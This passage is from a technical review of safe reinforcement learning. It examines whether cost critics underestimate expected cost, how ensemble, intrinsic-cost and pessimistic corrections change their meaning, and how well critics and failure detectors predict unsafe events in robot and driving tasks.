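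Gao and colleagues made the same comparison for CPO and PID Lagrangian training, estimating each true value from 1,000 episodes. They found that the critics consistently and significantly underestimated cost in several environments. Using more episodes makes the estimates of the true values more precise. If discounted cost had a standard deviation of 10 between episodes, the standard error would be 1 with 100 episodes and about 0.3 with 1,000.

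In both comparisons, estimates were low in training runs that also went over budget. This doesn't establish that the low estimates caused the overruns, because a slow λ or a poor policy update could also cause them. An average gap can also hide errors that cancel, for example if the critic is 5 too low near hazards and 5 too high elsewhere.

The most recent measurements are more mixed. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) compared five off-policy methods on five Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with ten training runs per method and a cost limit of 10. Early in training, the cost estimates were too low, and the agents exceeded the limit in both training and tests. Later, the bias of the paper's own method, COX-Q, converged to 0, while the other four methods were either too conservative or unstable. All five methods already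 included some correction for underestimation, so these results are better evidence about the corrections than about an ordinary cost critic.

### Whether minimisation explains on-policy underestimation

CPO and PID Lagrangian training are on-policy, meaning they learn only from fresh experience of the current policy. The minimisation argument applies less well to them than to off-policy algorithms.

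An off-policy target is c + γQ_C(s′, a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose but that the agent may never have taken in that state. If the policy favours a′ because the critic underestimates its cost, the target includes that error. An on-policy target is c + γV_C(s′), and the costs in it followed actions that the agent took. If the policy moves towards an action with an underestimated cost, the next batch will include the action's actual cost, and the error should shrink. Gao and colleagues derive the bias for a Q_C critic, but their published algorithm trains a V_C critic and uses generalised advantage estimation.

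There are several other possible explanations:

- **Slow learning from zero.** Costs in these tasks are never negative, and a new network's outputs are usually close to 0. A half-trained critic will therefore tend to be too low, like the critic in the corridor that still gave 0 for cell 1 after two trips.
- **Rare costs.** A batch often contains no example of a rare collision, as with the careful policy beside the hazard. Most batches then push the estimate towards 0, and an occasional batch pushes it sharply up. Li and colleagues attribute the early underestimation in their navigation tasks to sparse costs and consider it the major bottleneck there, ahead of how the agent explores.
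- **A changing policy.** The critic lags behind the policy, so it will be too low while an agent that is learning to move reaches hazards more often.
- **Units.** Gao and colleagues normalise costs in their implementation. Any comparison with measured cost has to undo that scaling, or the gap will partly reflect a difference in units.

If a critic's estimates start at zero and rise slowly, the resulting underestimation should shrink as training goes on, so slow learning does not easily explain underestimation that lasts. Rare costs and a changing policy can persist for longer. Training an agent on reward alone, alongside a cost critic that has no influence on the policy, would test the minimisation argument. Minimisation bias should disappear because nothing selects actions for their low cost estimates, so any remaining underestimation must have another cause.

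### What a constant error changes

As noted for Lagrangian PPO, a constant offset in the critic's output barely affects training. If the offset is b, the estimated one-step cost advantage becomes

c + γ(V_C(s′) + b) − (V_C(s) + b) = [c + γV_C(s′) − V_C(s)] − (1 − γ)b

Almost all of the error cancels, because b appears in both estimates.

Generalised advantage estimation adds these small shifts up to −(1 − γ)b/(1 − γw) in a long episode. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.95, an output that is 2 too low (b = −2) shifts the advantage by 0.34, compared with 0.02 for one step. This shift is still nearly the same for every action, so subtracting the batch's average advantage removes it. However, if the algorithm sets the value after the episode's final step to 0, that step keeps the full error of −b because no later estimate cancels it.

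Training can therefore go well even when the critic's output is far from the correct value. For example, the Safety Gym robot that incurs a steady cost of 0.025 per step has a correct discounted value of 2.5. If the critic outputs 0.5 instead, the advantages hardly change. But an observer who multiplies that output by 1 − γ gets 0.005 per step, or 5 unsafe steps per episode, when the robot actually takes 25, its whole budget.

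Errors that differ between states harm training more than uniform ones. If the critic is accurate in a safe state but 4 too low in a dangerous one, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the estimated cost advantage of moving from the safe state to the dangerous one is 3.96 too low, and the policy update may encourage the move. Underestimation concentrated around hazards has this effect, so the average gap is a poor measure of the damage.

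In many off-policy methods, even a constant error matters, because the λ update uses the critic's estimate, averaged over stored states, instead of measured cost. Suppose the budget is 25 in discounted terms, the true cost is 28 and the critic's estimate is 5 too low. The estimate is then 23, so λ falls even though the policy is over budget. λ stops changing only when the estimate reaches 25, when the true cost is 30. The policy can settle there, and the λ update would not reveal the problem.

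### Upper bounds from several critics

Wu and colleagues correct the estimate by training several cost critics on the same data from different initial weights. They replace the single estimate with an upper confidence bound (UCB):

Q_UCB = average of the critics + k × standard deviation of the critics

If six critics estimate a policy's cost at 18, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 27, their average is 22 and their standard deviation is 2.9. The bound, which is the average plus k standard deviations, is 23.4 with k = 0.5 and 27.8 with k = 2, so k determines whether the policy appears to meet a budget of 25. Wu and colleagues used six critics for Safety Gym and four for simulated running robots, with k = 0.5 on all tasks but one.

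The margin makes the agent more cautious, which can cost reward. To reduce that loss, their full method, the conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), also changes the weight on cost in the policy update. It uses

max(0, λ − κ(d − Q_UCB))

where κ is a positive constant. With λ = 1 and κ = 10, the weight is 1 when the bound is exactly on budget, 1.5 when it is 0.05 over and 0.5 when it is 0.05 under. The penalty therefore responds immediately, without waiting for λ to change. This keeps the policy from swinging back and forth, so the agent collects more data about similar behaviour, the critics come to agree and the margin shrinks. In the two tasks that Wu and colleagues plotted, the standard deviation decayed towards 0 and the upper bound approached the measured cost.

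An ablation gives some evidence that underestimation causes constraint violations. With k set to 0, which removes the margin but keeps the rest of CAL, the agents exceeded the budget much more often, and on two of the Safety Gym tasks they never settled within it. A larger k generally lowered cost, but too large a value also reduced reward. This shows that a higher estimate makes the agent safer, but not that k = 0.5 makes the estimate accurate.

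Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where the policy bid for ad slots and had to meet each advertiser's target return on investment. The policy was updated weekly. In the fourth week, CAL missed the target in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and it brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. The test compared whole algorithms, so the cost estimate may account for only part of the difference.

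The method's main weakness is that disagreement between critics measures only some kinds of error. If none of the six critics has been trained on a collision, all of them may output 0, which makes both the standard deviation and the upper bound 0. Wu and colleagues found that the bound overestimated cost early in training for a running robot, but not on a Safety Gym task with sparse costs. Li and colleagues report a similar limitation in COX-Q, whose critics may not differ enough in unfamiliar situations because they learn from highly correlated updates.

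A simpler correction takes the higher of two critics' estimates. In the example with two actions of cost 10, the expected minimum rises from 9 to 10.25, slightly above the true cost, if the critics' errors are independent. If the two critics always make the same errors, it stays at 9. Gao and colleagues tried taking the higher estimate with PID Lagrangian training on two Goal tasks and found that it reduced underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the rest to remaining correlation between the two networks.

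*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea after training, in a shield that checks a deployed agent's actions using the highest of four cost estimates. If an action's true cost is 10 and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, the highest of the four averages 11.75. The paper presents this pessimism as a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely where the critics disagree. Of the tasks it reports, a simulated running robot had the largest prediction errors and also behaved more conservatively.

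### Extra cost near remembered danger

Gao and colleagues raise the estimate only in places that resemble past unsafe states. Their method, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. It compresses each state with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and compares the agent's current state with the nearest stored ones. The extra "intrinsic" cost is

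c_I = √(sum of K over the nearest stored states), where K = ξ / (distance² + ξ)

with ξ = 0.001 and, in their experiments, ten neighbours. If all ten are identical to the current state, c_I is 3.2. If all are at a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE then normalises these values and adds them to the critic's target:

c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′)

The weight β depends on the critic's measured error. MICE compares the estimate with the discounted cost along recent trajectories, then raises β if the estimate was too low and lowers it if too high. It also multiplies β by γ^n at the n-th update, so the extra cost fades over time. The proof that the critic converges to the true value relies on this decay and assumes a finite problem with values stored in a table.

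MICE's estimates were well above those of the comparison methods, and their bias approached 0 when measured against averages over 1,000 episodes. MICE also reduced constraint violations while earning similar or better reward on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with six training runs per method. MICE raises estimates that are too low, whatever the reason, so its success does not show that minimisation caused the underestimation.

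In another MICE experiment, a constant of 3, 5 or 15 replaced the intrinsic cost. Reward fell, and the agent violated the constraint more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. This fits the calculation above, because adding the same amount everywhere gives the policy no information about which actions are dangerous. MICE's additions vary from state to state, so they can change how actions rank by estimated cost as well as the overall level of the estimates.

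For the version of MICE based on CPO, the worst-case limit on the next policy's cost falls by I, the expected discounted total of the added costs. This makes little practical difference. With the numbers used earlier for CPO, an I of 5 would lower the limit from 165 to 160, still far above the budget of 25. The memory also holds unsafe states from the previous iteration only, so a policy that has avoided such states for a while will leave few of them to compare with.

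### Critics trained to be pessimistic

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the pessimism into the critic's training. Their critic estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode. Its loss is

α(−E_policy[Q_C] + E_data[Q_C]) + ½E[(Q_C − target)²]

The squared error pulls the estimate towards the usual temporal-difference target. The bracket after α raises estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. If the critic stores its values in a table, minimising this loss for a fixed target gives

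Q_C(s, a) = target + α(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1)

where μ is the share of the recorded data in which the agent took action a in state s.

Suppose the data contains two actions equally often, the current policy takes the first 90% of the time, and α is 0.1. The critic adds 0.08 to the first action's failure probability and subtracts 0.08 from the second's. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is 0.064 too high, so it is pessimistic, as intended. But the estimate for the rarely chosen action is below its target, which would falsely reassure an observer who wants to know what would happen if the agent did something unusual. If the data came entirely from the current policy, each action's share of the data would equal its share of the policy's choices, and the correction would vanish.

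The agent also uses the critic to screen its actions. It samples an action from its policy and rejects it if the critic's estimate exceeds a threshold of (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the permitted failure probability and V is the average failure rate in the previous round of training. At γ = 0.99, with χ = 0.1 and V = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005. If the agent rejects 100 samples, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Errors in the critic therefore affect the agent's behaviour directly, as well as through the policy update.

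In five simulated tasks covering navigation, manipulation and walking, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the next policy's failure probability. The bound falls by Δ/(1 − γ) if the critic overestimates the cost advantage by Δ on average, so an overestimate of 0.001 would lower it by 0.1 at γ = 0.99. However, the bound includes the same large term as CPO's. With a trust region of 0.01, that term is 1.4 even if the largest expected cost advantage is only 0.001, which is already above the maximum probability of 1. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

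*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* includes this kind of critic in its comparison with known safety values. The critic overestimated danger, as intended, but by different amounts in different states. The error appeared to follow how steeply the safety value changed from one state to the next, so subtracting a constant would not have recovered the true values.

### Fixed datasets and quantile critics

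Underestimation is harder to correct in offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset. When an online agent takes an action whose cost the critic underestimates, it records the resulting costs, and the critic can learn from them. Offline training collects no new data, so the underestimate can persist indefinitely.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, combine two corrections. They subtract α times the average cost estimate for the policy's actions from the critic's loss, which pushes those estimates up. They also train an ensemble of critics and compare its upper confidence bound with the budget. When the bound is well below the budget, the policy update optimises for reward. When it is well above, the update reduces cost, and in between it combines the two. A separate penalty keeps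 the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, which the critic was trained on.

On four speed-limit tasks, their agents' costs were between 0% and 89% of the limit. CPQ, another pessimistic method in the comparison, shows that deliberate pessimism about cost can make an agent useless on one task and still fail to make it safe on another. With the ant robot, it incurred no cost but had a normalised reward of −1.01, on a scale where the dataset's worst episode scores 0 and its best scores 1. With the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, its cost was nearly 15 times the limit.

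Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, learns a range of possible future costs instead of a single average. It pools the quantiles from several critics, sorts them and drops the lowest ones. If the pooled values are 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, their average is 3.3, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 5. On the speed-limit tasks, this produced test costs close to 0 against a cost limit of 5, so the agents were much more cautious than the constraint required.

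On the navigation tasks, where costs are sparse, dropping quantiles could hold back learning, so Li and colleagues kept all of them and used an upper bound on the costliest outcomes to update the policy and λ. This is the version whose estimation bias converged to 0. One caveat to their comparison with CAL on these tasks is that they ran CAL with one training update per environment step, rather than the 20 Wu and colleagues had used, to keep it from becoming too conservative.

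### What the corrected number measures

Each correction changes the meaning of the critic's output:

| Correction | What the number estimates | Is expected cost still available? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble upper bound (CAL) | Expected cost plus a margin for disagreement | Yes, as the average of the critics, though it may be too low |
| Highest of several critics | Expected cost plus a margin that depends on their errors | Roughly, as their average, if the maximum is not part of the training target |
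| Intrinsic cost (MICE) | Expected cost plus an addition near past unsafe states | Only when the addition has faded |
| Conservative safety critic | Failure probability, raised for actions that the policy favours | No |
| Dropping the lowest quantiles | Average of the costlier outcomes | Not if the shortened list is the training target |

CAL is the easiest of these to use for monitoring. Each of its critics learns from an ordinary cost target, and the algorithm adds the margin only when it updates the policy and λ. A designer could train with the upper bound and show an observer both the average and the spread of the critics' estimates. In MICE and the conservative safety critic, the correction is part of what the network learns, so an observer who wants expected cost would need a separate critic.

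The size of a correction can also change during training. If the six critics in the example above came to agree on 22, CAL's upper bound would fall from 23.4 to 22 with no change in how the agent behaves. MICE's estimate can also fall without a change in behavior as β shrinks. Neither drop would show that the agent had become safer.

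## How well cost critics predict unsafe events

A cost critic that underestimates cost can still give useful warnings if its output rises before unsafe events and stays low otherwise. Recent tests show that safety critics and failure detectors can identify dangerous states much better than chance. However, researchers designed most of these critics specifically to predict failures, and in some of the tests most alarms were false.

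### How to test a warning

Consider two faulty critics. One always outputs half the true expected cost, so its estimates are far off, but it puts states in the right order of danger. The other outputs the average cost for every state. Its average error is zero, and it gives no warning at all. No single measure exposes both faults, so a proper test needs several:

- Average error is the mean difference between the estimate and the cost that follows. Researchers who found underestimation in cost critics measured this.
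- Calibration compares predictions with outcomes among states that have similar predictions. If a critic gives 1,000 states a failure probability of 0.2, about 200 of them should lead to a failure.
- Ranking accuracy is the extent to which more dangerous states get higher outputs. It does not depend on scale, so the critic that halves every cost would score perfectly.
- The missed-hazard rate is the share of dangerous states that fall below the alarm threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe states that fall above it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards but adds false alarms.
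- Lead time is how long before the event the alarm comes. An alarm one step before a collision may be correct but too late to help.

When unsafe events are rare, even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 1% of states precede an unsafe event, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 states, 100 precede an unsafe event, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe states, or 495. Only 90 of the 585 warnings are correct, or about 15%.

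If 10% of states preceded an unsafe event, the same detector would be right in 67% of its warnings. So as training makes an agent safer, a larger share of the warnings will be false, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Still, in the 1% example, a flagged state is about 15 times as likely as the average state to precede an unsafe event, and only about 1 in 900 unflagged states precedes one. Warnings this accurate may be good enough for slowing a robot down, but not for shutting it off.

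### Predicting falls and contacts in a walking robot

Ovinnikov and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a critic that predicts discounted future cost. They trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, to walk over rough terrain in simulation. Their method, predictive safety curricula, uses the critic to find the terrain and random conditions where the robot is most at risk, then trains the robot more on them.

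The cost has three parts: the torso tilting by more than 60 degrees, the legs folding to within 0.35 metres of the centre of the body, and the thighs or shanks touching something with a force above 1 newton. The critic is a separate network that learns 32 quantiles of this cost, with a discount factor of 0.99. It affects the policy only through the choice of training conditions, because the algorithm does not subtract the cost from the reward or include it in the policy's loss. However, the reward itself penalises the same failures and collisions, which also trains the policy to avoid them.

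Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the critic's predictions over six training runs. The average of the 32 quantiles, which corresponds to an ordinary cost estimate, had a Spearman correlation of 0.773 with the discounted cost that followed. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Even a perfect critic would probably score below 1, because an episode's cost also depends on chance.

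They then tested whether high outputs came before unsafe events in the next 100 steps, or 2 seconds. For this they used the critic's tail estimate, the average of its top two quantiles:

| | Torso collision, which ends the episode | Thigh or shank contact |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall gain | 0.079 | 0.461 |
| Top-decile lift | 6.88 | 2.81 |

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous states that trigger a warning. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random score would have an area equal to the event rate, so the gain is the area minus the event rate. Top-decile lift is the event rate among the 10% of states with the highest scores, divided by the event rate among all states.

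At this lift, an alarm that sounded for the top 10% of states would cover 68.8% of the states that precede a collision and miss the other 31.2%.

Most of those alarms would probably be false. In the paper's main evaluation, about 5% to 10% of episodes ended in a collision. A full episode has 2,000 steps, and at most 100 steps of a failed episode count as preceding the collision, so the share of dangerous states was probably below 1%. If 0.5% of states were dangerous, only 3.4% of the states in the top 10% would precede a collision, or one correct alarm in 29. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards.

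The lower lift for contacts may reflect how common they are rather than worse prediction by the critic. A lift of 2.81 means that at most 36% of states precede a contact, but the actual rate could be close to that. If it were 30%, even a perfect score would have a lift of only 3.33, and 84% of the critic's alarms in the top 10% would be right. The diagnostics table gives gains and lifts but not event rates, so the precision of either alarm has to be estimated.

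All five results measure ranking and would stay the same if the critic doubled every output. They show that the critic ranks visited states usefully, but not that an output of 5 means an expected cost of 5. They also do not show that the ranking would hold for a new policy or for terrain unlike the test terrain. The critic received noise-free simulator information that a real robot might lack, and Ovinnikov and colleagues discarded the critic before the hardware trials.

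Those trials show that the critic's predictions were useful for training but did not cover every kind of contact. On average, shank collisions occurred in 10.7 of every 100 crossings of a raised step with the new method, compared with 29.0 with a curriculum based on learning progress, but foot scuffs rose from 14.3 to 29.0 per 100 crossings. The cost did not include foot contacts, so the critic was not trained to predict them. Even an accurate cost critic cannot be expected to predict dangers that its designer left out of the cost.

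### A hazard critic trained on recorded data

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for a hazard critic trained on a fixed dataset. The critic, a type of reachability value, estimates the worst safety violation that will follow an action if the agent then behaves as safely as the recorded data allows. Safe states have a violation value of −1 and unsafe states have a value of 25, and the critic classifies an action as unsafe when its estimate is above 0.

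These settings make the critic cautious. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with probability p, and otherwise to a state from which no violation follows. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the correct estimate is

−0.01 + 0.99 × (25p − (1 − p))

This is above 0 when p exceeds about 3.9%, so a threshold of 0 flags even fairly unlikely violations and is likely to produce false alarms.

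To measure accuracy, Keswani and colleagues ran their trained agents and counted a step as unsafe if any cost occurred at that step or later in the episode. Their "false positive" is an unsafe step that the critic classified as safe, so the table below lists it as a missed hazard. The last column is calculated from their published rates:

| Task | Missed hazards | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
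|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, running | 25.7% | 32.4% | 26% |
| Car, circling | 12.5% | 21.9% | 44% |
| Ant, circling | 22.1% | 31.2% | 47% |
| Ant, speed limit | No unsafe steps | 9.2% | 0% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | No unsafe steps | 20.3% | 0% |

The paper's own "precision" is the share of steps classified as safe on which no cost followed, and it ranges from 89.7% to 100%. These scores are high partly because unsafe steps were a minority (about 14% to 26% in the three tasks that had any), so a critic that classified every step as safe would have scored at least 74%. Over half the alarms were false in every task, which is more relevant to someone deciding whether to respond to an alarm.

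The actions the agent takes probably include a disproportionate share of the critic's mistakes, because the agent uses the critic to choose them. At each step, the agent generates 16 possible actions, discards those the critic classifies as unsafe, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among the rest. An unsafe action gets through only if the critic underestimates its danger. An alarm occurs only if the critic classifies all 16 actions as unsafe.

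Some missed hazards may not be critic errors. The critic estimates what happens if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on, but the test records what the agent actually did. The critic can correctly rate a state as escapable, and the agent can still make a mistake 50 steps later. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates reflect both the critic and the agent's later actions. False alarms are stronger evidence of critic error, because a truly unavoidable violation will occur unless the episode ends first.

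The published error rates for the car imply that about 970 of the 6,000 test steps preceded a violation, but the paper's main results list an average cost of zero for that task. The two sets of results presumably come from different runs. In the main results, all the agents met their cost limits on average, so an agent can satisfy its constraint while its critic misses up to a quarter of the unsafe steps.

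### A critic with a fixed horizon

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot would avoid a terminal failure, such as a fall, for a set number of steps. They used an ensemble of five critics and averaged the most pessimistic predictions.

They compared it with a predictor modelled on SafeFall, a system that predicts falls in humanoid robots. SafeFall learns from different labels. Its training treats the first two-thirds of an episode as safe, the last 100 milliseconds before a fall as unsafe, and the time in between as ambiguous. Ju and colleagues tested both predictors in simulation while pushing the robot at random. Here too, "false positive" means a missed hazard:

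| | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed hazards, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Lead time, flat ground | 0.60 s | 0.24 s |
| Lead time, uneven ground | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The receding-horizon critic missed fewer failures and gave earlier warnings, but raised more than four times as many false alarms. The comparison uses one threshold for each predictor. With a lower threshold, SafeFall would also have missed fewer hazards and raised more false alarms, so these results do not show which predictor ranks states better.

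The error rates cover only the last five steps of each episode, because SafeFall is designed to predict over a short horizon. They do not measure how often either predictor would interrupt a robot walking normally. The lead times are averages over the failures each predictor detected, so missed failures do not reduce them.

On flat ground, the critic's average warning came 30 steps before the failure. The paper lists a prediction horizon of 5 steps, and a separate experiment favours 25, or half a second. Under either horizon, the training labels mark a state 30 steps before a failure as safe. Some of the early warning may therefore come from a general tendency to overestimate risk, which would also explain part of the false-alarm rate.

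The paper also reports an accuracy of 55% to 62% for both predictors, which is hard to reconcile with the error rates. A critic that misses 8.0% of unsafe cases and raises false alarms in 7.4% of safe ones must have an accuracy between 92% and 93%, whatever the proportion of unsafe cases. The missed-hazard and false-alarm rates should therefore be treated as provisional.

The critic's output has the form of a probability, but its training method gives reason to doubt its calibration. Failures become rare as the robot improves, so the algorithm stores safe and unsafe examples separately and draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones. Ju and colleagues write that continuing to replay unsafe examples helps maintain calibration. Replay should reduce forgetting of rare failures, but drawing so many unsafe examples also leads the critic to overestimate how common failure is. If 1% of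 real states precede a failure, a classifier trained on this mix would assign a failure probability of about 80% to a state whose true risk is 1%. Lower training weights for distant failures reduce the distortion somewhat, but the output would still need rescaling to represent a real probability.

### A critic for whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that predicts the safety of a whole manoeuvre before the agent starts it. Each manoeuvre is an option, the reinforcement learning term for a behaviour that lasts several steps. Here, each option drives a car in a simulated city to the next intersection in a particular direction, and the critic estimates the probability that the car will arrive without breaking a safety rule.

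A hand-written set of logical rules gives the probability that each step is safe, and the algorithm multiplies these probabilities. If every step of a ten-step drive is 99% safe, the whole drive is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% safe. Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise, so the critic has cleaner training data than most cost critics would.

Heat maps of the critic's predictions across the city are offered as evidence that it is accurate. When school is in session, the critic correctly predicts low safety for driving towards the pedestrians near the school and, on one map, for entering a military zone. The maps show that the critic identifies danger in the right places, but they don't show how often it misses hazards or raises false alarms.

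If the agent commits fewer violations when the algorithm uses a critic to steer it away from unsafe options, that is indirect evidence that the critic can predict them. On a map where the car repeats its previous action 30% of the time, a critic trained in advance reduced violations during training by 99% compared with a Lagrangian method, while one that learned alongside the agent reduced them by 80%. The difference suggests that the critic trained alongside the agent missed more hazards before it had enough experience.

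An advantage of the option critic over an ordinary cost critic is that its correct output does not change when the agent learns to choose different manoeuvres, because its predictions are based on the agent finishing the chosen manoeuvre in a fixed way. It would still need retraining if the city or the manoeuvres themselves changed.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

In most of these detectors, the designer fixes the threshold in advance. Conformal prediction instead uses held-out episodes to set a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate even when the critic's output is badly calibrated.

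In the simplest version of the method, the designer runs a fixed policy until there are 99 safe episodes that the critic did not train on, and records the critic's highest output in each one. The designer uses the 95th lowest of these 99 numbers as the threshold. If a new safe episode comes from the same source as the other 99, the critic's highest output in it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

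This 5% applies to a whole episode, so it is much stricter than a 5% rate per step. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of steps, 92% of safe episodes would have at least one false alarm within the first 50 steps.

*SAFE* (2025) applies a version of this method to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. It trains a small network to compute a failure score from the model's internal activations. Each complete training episode is labeled as a success or failure, so the designer does not have to mark when a failure began. The labels record failures to complete the task, such as dropping a pot, which may not be unsafe.

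The threshold varies over time. At each time step, it is the average score of successful held-out episodes plus a margin. This matters because one version of the detector adds up its scores as the episode goes on, so a threshold suited to the beginning would be too low by the end. The method chooses the margins so that a new successful episode stays below the threshold throughout with a probability of, for example, 95%. (In *SAFE*, a "false positive" is an alarm during a successful episode, the opposite of its meaning in the two studies above.)

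The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also does not give the probability that an alarm is correct. *SAFE* describes an alarm under a 95% threshold as declaring failure with a "nominal confidence" of 95%, which is easy to misread as that probability. If a detector catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful episodes, only 15% of its alarms are correct when 1% of episodes fail, as in the earlier example, but 95% are correct when half of episodes fail. The second case is more typical of vision-language-action models on unfamiliar tasks, where success rates are around 30% to 60%.

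A designer could use the same method to limit missed hazards by calibrating on failed episodes. A 5% limit requires at least 19 failed episodes. If the agent fails in 1% of episodes, collecting 19 failures would take about 1,900 episodes, and more as the agent becomes safer.

### When the policy or environment changes

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if the same policy produced all of them independently in the same range of environments. If the policy or environment changes, the assumption fails and the 5% guarantee no longer applies.

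Suppose the highest scores in safe episodes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.95. If a new floor surface raises every score by 0.2, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 25%. If it lowers every score by 0.2, false alarms disappear but the detector misses more hazards. In both cases, the detector ranks episodes on the new surface as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would not reveal the change in error rates.

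*SAFE* tests how well ranking transfers to new tasks. It measures ranking by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A random score gives 50%. Averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark, the simpler version of its detector scored 81.4% on tasks like those in its training data and 78.0% on unseen tasks. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of the activations from familiar ones fell from 80.3% to 67.5%. Unfamiliar activations can simply mean that the task is new, so they are a poor sign of failure when a robot is often given new tasks.

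The loss was larger for some models. For one, the other version of the detector fell from 93.0% to 84.5%. The paper calibrates its thresholds on familiar tasks, so the false-alarm guarantee does not strictly apply to unseen ones, even where ranking remains good.

Ju and colleagues found a similar decline. Their critic was trained on flat ground, and its missed-hazard rate more than doubled on uneven ground. Disagreement among the five critics tended to increase in unfamiliar conditions, so an observer could use it as a sign that the prediction is less reliable. But disagreement can also accompany false alarms. In one example on uneven ground, a version of their critic that uses a simulator to predict the next state gave a safety estimate of about 0.5, while its estimate for the state the robot actually reached was close to 1.

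In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, so a threshold calibrated halfway through training may not suit the final policy. The designer would then have to stop training, collect new episodes with the final policy and calibrate again. The threshold may also be wrong if the alarm changes what the agent does. If an operator stops the robot after an alarm and prevents an accident, the episode looks like a false alarm. Calibration episodes should therefore either come from a simulator in which the alarm has no effect, or include the operator's response and be treated as a test of the whole system.

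### Evidence for each kind of failure

The evidence that cost critics are predictive is strongest for unsafe events. In the walking-robot study, the critic usefully ranked risk over the next 2 seconds. The hazard critic and the receding-horizon critic each caught roughly three-quarters or more of the cases their own tests defined as unsafe. These figures are not directly comparable, because one test counts a violation at any later point in the episode and the other covers only the last five steps.

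None of these five studies tests whether a critic can predict that an episode will exceed its cost budget. The hazard critic's test comes closest, but it counts any later cost as unsafe, so it would test for overruns only if the budget were zero. A suitable test would add the cost so far to the predicted remaining cost at several points in each episode, then check how often episodes predicted to exceed the budget did so. A critic that predicts unsafe events well might still predict overruns poorly, because it would also have to predict how long unsafe behaviour lasts.

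Ranking accuracy is of little use for detecting constraint violations, because what matters there is the critic's average error. If a policy's true expected cost is 40 and its critic halves every estimate, the ranking is perfect, but the average estimate is 20, so the policy appears to meet a budget of 25. Given the measured underestimation, there is little reason to trust an uncorrected critic's average estimate. Running the policy for 100 episodes and averaging the cost usually gives a better one.

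The evidence also applies mainly to purpose-built critics. None of the five studies tests the cost critic from an ordinary Lagrangian PPO or CPO run as an alarm. The nearest equivalent is the average output of the walking-robot critic, which estimates discounted cost with a discount factor of 0.99, as many standard critics do. Its correlation of 0.773 is encouraging, but the walking robot's policy update did not use the critic's estimates, so the update could not cause minimisation bias. Lagrangian PPO and CPO do use these estimates to update the policy, so a standard critic could rank states less accurately, especially for the actions its policy has come to prefer.

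## When a cost estimate can be read as a safety signal

People who call a cost critic interpretable may mean one of three things. The first is that its output has a stated unit, so a person knows what a value of 3 measures. The second is that it estimates the cost of each hazard separately, so the person knows which danger an estimate concerns. The third is that its output explains why the agent acts as it does.

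An ordinary cost critic's estimate has a unit, which in Safety Gym is the discounted number of future unsafe steps under the current policy. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) argue for measures of this kind in general, because users can easily read a number in the same units as the agent's results, whereas a gap between two action probabilities does not show how much harm a mistake would do.

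A cost estimate can have a unit without explaining the agent's actions. Suppose a designer trains a robot on reward alone and adds a critic that learns cost from the recorded steps without influencing the policy. With enough data, the critic could give the exact expected cost in every state, but it could not explain any of the robot's actions, because the robot would have learned the same policy without the critic. Conversely, if a shield rejects actions using a deliberately pessimistic critic, the critic's output explains the rejection but is not an estimate of expected cost.

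The argument for reading a cost critic as a safety signal has four premises:

1. The cost function captures the harm that people care about.
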